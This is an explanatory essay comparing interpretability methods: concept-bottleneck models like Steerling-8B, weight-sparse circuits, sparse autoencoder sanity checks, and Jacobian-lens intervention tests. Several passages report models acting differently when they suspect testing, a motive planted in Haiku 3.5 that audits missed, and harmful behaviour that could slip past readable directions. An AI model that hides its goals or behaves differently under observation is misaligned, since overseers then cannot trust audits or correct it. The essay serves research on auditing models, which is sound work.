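### Five conditions for an explanation

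To get such a guarantee, Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for any explanation that divides an output among parts of a model.

They call the first requirement nativeness, meaning that the parts must belong to the computation that produces the output. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a frozen model doesn't meet it, because its list of feature strengths exists only in the autoencoder. A feature may still correspond to something the model uses, but researchers have to show that separately. Adebayo cites experiments in which autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, so good scores on those tests are not enough to show it.

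Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δ is the observed change in a token's score, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, and ξ is the error one is willing to accept, then:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Predictions based on linear probes can be badly wrong. Suppose a probe detects Russian speakers with near-perfect accuracy, and an analyst infers that removing its direction will lower the score of a Russian word by 2. If the model doesn't use that information, the score will hardly change, and the prediction will be off by about 2.

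An intervention must also be valid, meaning that training has prepared the model for it. Some methods measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a vector of zeros or a random token. Ordinary language models are rarely or never trained on such inputs, so the output may change because the input is strange, regardless of how much the missing word matters. Ablating a direction in the residual stream carries a similar risk if the result is unlike any activation the model normally produces.

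The fourth condition, interpretation, is that the description people read must be true of the part it describes. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows how a label can go wrong. He trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, depending on how strongly he adds it to the stream. One behaviour is a negative tone, so the label "negative tone" would be right at one strength and wrong at the other three. In a second experiment, he found two vectors that each steer for their own task, while their sum steers for an unrelated third one.

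Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is typical. He replies that vectors obtained by averaging activations or training sparse autoencoders are no more natural. Unlike Guide Labs, he concludes that researchers should evaluate interventions more rigorously, whatever model they study.

Finally, coverage requires that the named parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and that the explanation report what is left. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of tokens but not the share of the prediction they account for, so the list alone doesn't show how much is missing.

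Supporters of post-hoc methods can reasonably reject nativeness, because it rules out every detachable tool by definition. An auditor needs to know whether the model uses the direction a tool has found, and can test this by intervening on it. The other conditions are harder to dismiss, because each excludes a way an explanation could mislead someone who acts on it.

### Equal accuracy, different insides

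Equally accurate models can work differently inside, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Madsen and colleagues cite work on models with nearly identical accuracy in which the same feature of the same case counted for the outcome in one model and against it in another. Even a perfect post-hoc explanation therefore describes only the model that a particular training run happened to produce.

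A model can perform well without having orderly internals. Adebayo describes a transformer that was trained on Manhattan taxi journeys and gave almost perfect turn-by-turn directions. When researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its behaviour, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

The Rashomon effect is a weaker objection for someone auditing a deployed model, because the explanation has to fit only that model. It matters more to a developer who wants explanations to stay comparable across versions. Some differences between runs are also superficial, like the rotation that separated McCann's copies of Pythia.

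To solve this, Guide Labs chooses a list of concepts before training and makes every run use it. The weights will still differ between runs, and the rest of the network can vary as freely as before, but a concept such as "medicine" will be on the list each time, with the same description.

### A concept layer before the output

Other researchers built more readable networks before Guide Labs did. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, classify an input by first scoring it on named concepts. In language models, softmax linear units (2022) replace the MLP's usual activation function to make fewer neurons active at once. Backpack models (2023) give each word several "sense" vectors that people can inspect.

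Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger attempt, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Most of it is a transformer, but it is trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. One can hide a word in the prompt and measure how the output changes. This test is valid only if the altered prompt resembles the model's training inputs, which it does here because those also contain hidden tokens.

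The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. It splits the final stream vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from known concepts, which have names and descriptions fixed before training. The second, û, comes from about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The last, ε, is whatever the other two do not reproduce. Each concept has a learned vector, and a small network computes the concept's strength, between 0 and 1, from h. In the final version, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones contribute at each token.

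An example with a two-number stream shows how this accounts exactly for a token's score. The stream is h = (2.5, 2). The known concepts "medicine" and "Russia" have the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 2), and a discovered concept has the vector (−1, 2). The unembedding rows are (2, −1) for "dose" and (0, 1) for "Moscow".

| Part | Strength | Vector it adds | Share of the score for "dose" | Share of the score for "Moscow" |
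|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (known) | 0.8 | (2.4, 0.8) | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Russia (known) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concept 17 (discovered) | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Leftover | | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | | (2.5, 2) | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If we set the strength of "medicine" to zero and hold the other parts fixed, the score for "dose" falls by exactly 4, as the table predicts. A similar table gave the wrong answer for the toy model with tokens A and B, because deleting the attention output also changed the MLP's output. That cannot happen here, since only the unembedding comes after the concept layer, and it is linear. The error ξ in the agreement condition is therefore zero for edits to this layer.

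An exact sum is easy to get, however, because the leftover term makes the parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, even if their vectors are random. An analyst could get an equally exact sum from a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model's last layer by treating its reconstruction error as one more part. Steerling differs in that its training encourages the known concepts to match their names and the leftover to stay small.

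### How training gives the concepts their meaning

The labels say which concepts occur in a passage but not at which token. From the strengths kₜ that a concept has at each token t, the training code calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

p = 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − kₜ)

If the strengths at three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, then p = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.92. Training pushes p towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not, so a concept needs to be strong at only one token in a passage that has its label.

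Additional loss terms train the discovered concepts to represent what the known concepts miss, and penalise overlap between the two. Training also deletes the leftover at random, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later, so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily.

These measures can still allow concept leakage. For example, the strength of "sports" might also carry information about gender, because this helps the model predict the next word. Editing "sports" would still have the predicted effect, but its name would no longer describe everything it did. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues started training with the true labels in place of the predicted strengths, then gradually switched to the model's own predictions.

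To measure coverage, they add up the absolute contributions of the known part, the discovered part and the leftover, and calculate the share that comes from the first two. For "dose", the known part contributes 4 − 1 = 3, so the share is (3 + 0.8) / (3 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 83 percent. Steerling's average on new text was about 88 percent. This includes the discovered concepts, such as two that Adebayo mentions, one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages. Someone still has to work out what these concepts mean after training, which is post-hoc interpretation again, though of vectors the model itself uses.

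The designers could eliminate the leftover by training the model without it. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model and decided that the loss of ability was too large. When Guide Labs deleted the leftover from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly, which suggests that most of what those tests measure passes through the concepts.

### Labelling 33,732 concepts

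No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one with other language models:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a model from the company Mistral tagged each with its topics, purpose, tone and so on. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that did not hang together.
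3. The Mistral model named and described the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. With some separate lists for tone and other attributes, the total came to 33,732 concepts.
4. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million passages to assign these concepts, and used it to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also ran a study with people. Annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. In 55 percent of responses, they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they called the words incoherent or noisy. Other annotators then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72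 or less.

The ratings covered only 34 concepts, and they tested whether the names suited the words, not whether Steerling used the concepts accordingly. To test that, the team took the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and had a language model judge how well they fitted the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, which is fairly good, but many of the names could still be only roughly right.

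The list also covers topics much better than motives. About 33,600 of its entries describe content, and only eight belong to a category the team calls alignment-relevant. An auditor looking for a hidden goal might find no known concept for it, much as Anthropic's sparse autoencoder had no feature for the motive the company had planted in Haiku 3.5.

### What happens below the concept layer

The exact sum starts from h, which the transformer produces near the end of its computation. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling generates a reply that recommends diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to the passage include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts describe the passage sensibly, but they don't explain why it recommends against buying the stock, because a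 reply that recommended the purchase could draw on the same concepts.

Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. The concept layer holds about 4 percent of Steerling's parameters, and they expect the share to fall below 1 percent in the largest models. The layer therefore adds little overhead, but most of the network remains an ordinary transformer. Finding out how the network arrived at "risk" would still require the post-hoc tools that Guide Labs criticises, or some other way to make the lower layers readable.

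The guarantee does not extend to steering. To steer Steerling, Guide Labs adds a concept's vector to the stream at many layers below the concept layer, so the effect passes through non-linear steps and is no longer exact. When the team tried this near the end of pretraining, about a third of the concepts it tested never became active, however strongly it added their vectors. The team attributed this to a failure of its own validity condition, since training had not included such additions. Including them in a later training stage improved the average results.

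### Setting almost every weight to zero

OpenAI's researchers simplified the network's internal steps instead of adding a layer of named concepts at the end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. At certain points in the network, they also allowed only about one in four activations to be non-zero.

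In an ordinary network, each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every coordinate of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over hundreds of them takes no extra connections. When most weights are zero, each neuron can reach only a handful of coordinates, and spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. Sparsity also prevents the stream from being rotated freely, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Individual coordinates are therefore no longer arbitrary and can be worth interpreting.

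To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as single neurons or the points where a component reads or writes one coordinate, joined by edges, which are non-zero weights. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, so it carried no information about the particular input. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size compared with a dense model is an average over these tasks.

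### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. One model matches the quotes using 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely.

In the first layer, two MLP neurons respond to the opening quote. One detects quotes and is positive for both kinds. The other distinguishes the type and is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Each writes its result to the stream at the position of the quote. Nine layers of the network are not needed for the task, and the information stays in the stream until an attention head in layer 10 reads it.

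At the position where the string should end, this head attends to earlier tokens where the quote detector is active and copies the quote type from them. Suppose, for example, that the opening quote gets a matching score of 5 and three other tokens get 0. Softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98 percent, for the quote. If its type is +1, the head adds about 0.98 to the stream at the final position, which raises the score for a double quote. If its type is −1, the head adds about −0.98, and the single quote gets the higher score.

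OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails at the task when they remove the circuit. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so the researchers think someone could have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance. But some of the circuit's nodes don't keep the same meaning across all the training text, so the description is most reliable for this task.

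### From quotes to brackets

A second circuit shows that this kind of understanding can predict mistakes. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A later attention head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability had the same problem with long lists, which suggests that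 they use a similar method.

This circuit is harder to isolate. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. For a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could describe the main steps but did not find a complete set of nodes with clear meanings. They had chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

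*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that on more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. OpenAI says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Making a sparse model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but Barez and colleagues note that interpretability is still difficult to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Later work, such as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights.

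Unlike Steerling's known concepts, the parts of a sparse model have no names, so people have to work out what each one does. The complete circuit for a complex behaviour in a more capable model could be too large for anyone to read, so OpenAI's researchers expect to need other AI systems to interpret it. They also say capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training could then expose every connection without giving people an explanation they could follow.

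## Whether a reading shows what the model actually uses

Supporters and critics of post-hoc interpretability first disagree about what a correct reading shows. A model's residual stream can contain information that has no effect on the output, so a tool can read the stream accurately without explaining what the model did. Critics conclude that developers have to design models to be readable. Supporters reply that researchers can change the stream and check whether the output changes as the reading predicts.

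Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the words an activation tends to make a model say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared near the top of the list in four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and checking whether the passage switched languages partway through.

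The team then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens. Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the team had inserted. Results were similar across eight passages. At the question's tokens, the reading "Spanish" was correct in all four tasks but explained the model's behaviour in only two. The model may have used the same direction at other tokens when it continued the text.

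### How to test for use

Suppose that "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0, 1, 0), and the stream at some layer is (3, 0.5, 2). Researchers can intervene on it in several ways:

| Intervention | What it does | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the "spider" part | (0, 0.5, 2) |
| Steering | Adds 4 units of "ant" | (3, 4.5, 2) |
| Swapping | Exchanges the amounts of "spider" and "ant" | (0.5, 3, 2) |

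Real directions overlap, so Gurnee and colleagues first work out how much of each one the activation h contains. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions, V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting amounts, and σ the operation that exchanges two numbers. Then:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The rest of the activation stays as it was.

If ablating a direction changes the answer, the model probably needed something in that direction, unless the altered stream is so unusual that it disrupts the model's computation in general. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Steering can make a direction seem more important than it is, because a large enough push may change behaviour even along a direction the model rarely uses. Swapping is a stricter test because researchers must predict the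 specific new answer, such as six legs instead of eight.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes another complication with long outputs. Suppressing the direction for "evaluation" might only stop the model from writing that word. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so the word's absence alone could change the model's later behaviour.

Every test also needs a baseline. A random direction of the same length shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. A tool built partly from random numbers shows how well a tool can score without learning much. Researchers can also test a tool on activations or models whose contents they know because they put them there.

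### Planted features

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, have done badly in tests where researchers knew the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of these directions at a time, in varying amounts. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once.

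| Kind of autoencoder | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all the features were equally common, the three kinds that failed still explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The team thinks TopK's strict limit on active features gave it fewer other ways to rebuild the data.

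In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four kinds explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The gap arises partly because the autoencoders found almost only the most common features. With the frequencies that the team chose, the most common 8 percent of features account for roughly 55 percent of all occurrences. But frequency can't explain the failure when all features were equally common. Rare features may also be the ones an auditor most needs, as with the hidden motive in Haiku 3.5. The result matters for tools that people use, since most of the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 are JumpReLU autoencoders.

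### Autoencoders that are partly random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. For Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that they had prevented from learning freely. In the most successful of these, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The scores that the team highlights are close:

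| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a feature's description predicts which passages activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature detects a labelled concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure is an intervention in which researchers copy some of the feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan. The edit is clean if the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. A partly random autoencoder passed this test as well as a trained one, so even an intervention can be too easy a test. One likely reason is that researchers use training to choose which features to copy, and 73,728 features can be combined in very many ways.

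However, training can still change a partly random direction substantially. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point. When the team froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the score for detecting labelled concepts did not fall, at 0.70 for both versions in one comparison. Training therefore matters more than the table suggests. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the autoencoders.

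Another check is whether two training runs find the same features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited computation, reconstruction can look finished while directions from different runs match hardly better than random directions do (within 1.5 percent). Longer training improved the match. This may partly explain why Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues found many features that recurred across autoencoders, while other researchers have found features unstable.

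### Autoencoders on random models

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the tool. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models useless at predicting text. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models' residual streams, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

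The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the team replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word was represented by a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests that high scores can come from features that track single words. A random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the word "dog", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they counted how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while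 those in random models still responded to only one token or a few.

The usual score measures only whether a feature's description is accurate. A feature that merely repeats the input can therefore score well, and a good score gives no evidence that later layers use the feature.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that the activations at one layer do not contain enough information to distinguish "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the recorded numbers, from "features of the model", which the model computes with.

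A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a network has to compute the absolute value of a number x. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The next layer adds the two outputs. For x = 3 the activations are (3, 0), and for x = −3 they are (0, 3).

A sparse autoencoder would find a feature for "positive" and a feature for "negative". It would rebuild every activation perfectly with only one feature active, and both descriptions would be right. But the next layer receives a total of 3 either way, so the model never uses the sign. Swapping the two strengths would reveal this, because the output would not change.

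The unused direction is easy to spot in this example. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's larger version, an MLP with 40,000 neurons carries out 80,000 small computations at once, and each computation leaves several unused directions. These directions can look meaningful to a researcher because each is related to something the model does compute.

They also point out that an autoencoder can merge properties that the model uses separately, as it might with language and subject in the Russian medical writing example. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what will happen if they change one part of the combination, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the combination is present.

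In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agrees that it contains no conclusive argument, and says this is why the title includes "may". They propose using more information about the model, such as its weights or the activations of several layers. The Jacobian lens already does some of this, because it derives its directions from how activations affect the output.

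### False statements in verbalizers' descriptions

Verbalizers, language models trained to describe another model's activations, often make plainly false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had received. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims were common and stayed about as frequent throughout training, even as the reconstruction of the activations improved.

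Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The team then deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstructed activation became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on the right subject also helped. The title of the wrong chronicle can still convey the right country and period, so rewarding good reconstruction does little to remove the error.

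Nobody can check a claim about what the model believes in this way, because there is no text to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed the circumstances that should affect the belief. They counted how many transcripts had descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 thought someone was testing it:

- In ordinary coding conversations, the share was 4 percent. It was above 5 percent for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.
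- Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the share on all six evaluations where the team tried it, and steering it away lowered the share.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic never raised the share, although some of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

This is good evidence that the verbalizer picks up something related to the model's suspicion, but it doesn't measure how strong the suspicion is or show that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. To show that effect, researchers have to change the suspicion and observe the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it steered Sonnet 4.5 away from such awareness and misaligned behaviour became more frequent.

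### Swapping soccer for rugby

The Jacobian lens has the best results so far on tests of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this with fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, choosing new answers from outside the model's ten most likely. After the swap, the new answer was among the five most likely in 88 percent of trials.

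That figure partly reflects how the lens finds its directions. It calculates which small changes make the model more likely to say a word, so adding one of them should have that effect. A more informative experiment started from directions that the team had found without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a part that a combination of 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder.

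| What the team swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | Not applicable | 88% |
| The part inside the lens's space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | About 93% | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their original strengths | About 93% | 0% |

Most of what the activation contains about a concept therefore has little effect on whether the model can name it. Even the 5 percent seems to depend on later layers turning the remainder back into lens directions, since it disappeared when the team prevented this.

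The team scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them, which makes the comparison less dramatic. A part with 6 or 7 percent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling strengthened it nearly four times as much as it strengthened the remainder. The experiment shows that the part inside the lens's space has much more effect for its size, but not that it would succeed in 59 percent of trials at its natural strength.

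To test whether these directions simply push the model to say a word, the team added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed a prompt stating that someone might have implanted a thought. The model wrote "lightning" when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply. The direction made the concept available for the model to report without forcing the word into the text immediately.

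### From reports to reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses lens directions to reach answers that require an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

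A simpler explanation is that the direction for "France" might resemble the direction for "Paris", so that swapping countries changes the capital directly. The team therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which is consistent with the model working out the animal before the number of legs. However, Nanda's replication on an open Qwen model did not reproduce this pattern, and swaps had a positive but weak effect on the model's reports.

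For 90 questions, the team also split vectors for the intermediate concepts into a part inside the lens's space and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance and changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of cases. The remainder did so in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the team held the relevant lens directions at their original strengths.

If the model uses a direction for general reasoning, swapping it for another should change the model's answers whatever the question is. Swapping France's direction for China's made the model answer questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, especially number words. The model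 may process small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

The team used ablation to test how much of the model's processing needs these directions. At each position, they removed the ten strongest, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell nearly to zero, but scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text hardly changed.

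These experiments are good evidence that Claude uses lens directions when it names a concept or reasons from one to another, but they do not show that everything important passes through those directions. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the lens directions, as continuing a Spanish passage seems to do. A reading that contains nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that the model is not behaving harmfully.

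The results also vary between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven groups of intervention experiments on a Qwen model and on two models that pass the stream through the same layers several times. The groups of experiments that succeeded differed among the three models, and the differences did not follow model size.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

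Models trained to be readable need the same tests. To find the circuit for a task in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, researchers prune the model, disabling as many nodes as possible without stopping it from doing the task. But a circuit that can do the task on its own may not be the one the full model uses.

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the method on three English-language tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Several tests suggested that the circuits could still misdescribe the model.

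In one experiment, a researcher made up a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The full model presumably has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

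In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two people in the sentences used for pruning always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people are men, only the first rule gives the right answer. The full model was right on 81 percent of such same-gender sentences. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that got nearly all of them wrong, so those circuits used a rule that the full model could not have been relying on.

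Normalisation accounts for part of the problem. Disabling nodes lowers the divisor in the final normalisation, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer that originally required many. When the researcher held the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger but not always more faithful.

The replication set disabled nodes to zero. OpenAI set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns pruning and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. OpenAI's circuit for closing brackets has better support than most, because it led to the correct prediction that the full model would make mistakes on long lists.

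### Concepts that carry hidden information

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. Deleting a concept changes the model's scores, so the concepts have a causal effect at this last step. A forum post is therefore too pessimistic about that step when it raises a similar worry, that training the layer to match labelled concepts might only make the model look readable. But the earlier layers may have determined what the model writes before it computes any concept, and the concepts' names may also be misleading.

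Concept leakage makes a name misleading without making it obviously wrong. In the example of "sports" and gender, suppose the concept's strength is 0.7 in passages about male athletes and 0.8 in passages about female ones. The concept adds 20 times its strength to the score for "she", while "he" always scores 15. "She" then scores 14 when the athlete is a man and 16 when the athlete is a woman, so the model uses a concept called "sports" to pick the right pronoun.

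Someone who checks this concept will find that it is strong only in passages about sport, and may well approve the name. To find the leak, researchers would have to compare the concept's strength in pairs of passages that differ only in the athlete's gender. They could then change the strength from 0.7 to 0.8 by hand and see whether the pronoun changes.

### What result would settle the matter

For any of these methods, the deciding result is a successful prediction about the complete model. Researchers should state the expected change before they intervene, use prompts that played no part in building the tool, and compare the result with a random intervention of the same size. What they need to predict depends on the method:

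| Method | Result that would show use | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Removing the direction changes the behaviour by about the predicted amount | Removing it does no more than removing a random direction |
| Jacobian lens | Swapping an intermediate concept gives the predicted answer, and does so at earlier layers than swapping the answer | Swapping the answer works just as well at every layer |
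| Sparse autoencoder | Editing features has the predicted effects, clearly more often than with a partly random autoencoder | The partly random autoencoder does equally well |
| Verbalizer | Editing one claim in a description changes behaviour that the edit does not name | Only words that appear in the edit become more likely |
| Sparse circuit | The circuit predicts the full model's mistakes on new kinds of prompt | The circuit and the full model disagree on those prompts |
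| Named concept layer | A concept's strength stays the same when only an unrelated property changes | The strength changes, and so does the output |

Some methods have passed versions of these tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, Opus 4.6 gave more odd numbers, although the edit did not mention any number. Replacing "spider" with "ant" meets the standard for the Jacobian lens on Claude, but the Qwen replication does not. Each success is evidence only about the model and kind of behaviour tested.

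Planting faults in models makes the tests easier to score, because researchers know what the tool should find, but it can also make the tests too easy to pass. Nanda suspects that training a model on a narrow subject can keep that subject active in the model all the time, so a tool may find a planted motive much more easily than one that arose by accident. A harder test would mix the training that plants the fault with a large amount of ordinary training, and check that the fault shows up only when the model acts on it.

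## What a readable model costs, and whether an existing one can be converted

A readable model that passed all these tests would still have to be affordable. If it cost about as much as an ordinary model, developers would have little practical reason to keep building models that need interpreting afterwards. Estimates of the added expense vary widely. OpenAI's researchers think a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense model, while Guide Labs reports that its concept layer adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale.

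Both can be right because sparse training restricts nearly every weight, while the concept layer restricts only the last step before the output and leaves the transformer below it dense.

### Why sparse weights cost so much

Graphics processors multiply matrices in large dense tiles, so setting a weight to zero doesn't by itself save any computation. A program can skip the zeros, but then it can't use the circuits built for dense tiles. On Nvidia's H100 processor, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, skipping the zeros is faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights are non-zero.

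Training the model also takes as much computation as training a large dense network, even though the finished model can use only a small fraction of that network's weights. After each step, the method keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. A weight that is zero now may be among the largest later, so training has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros.

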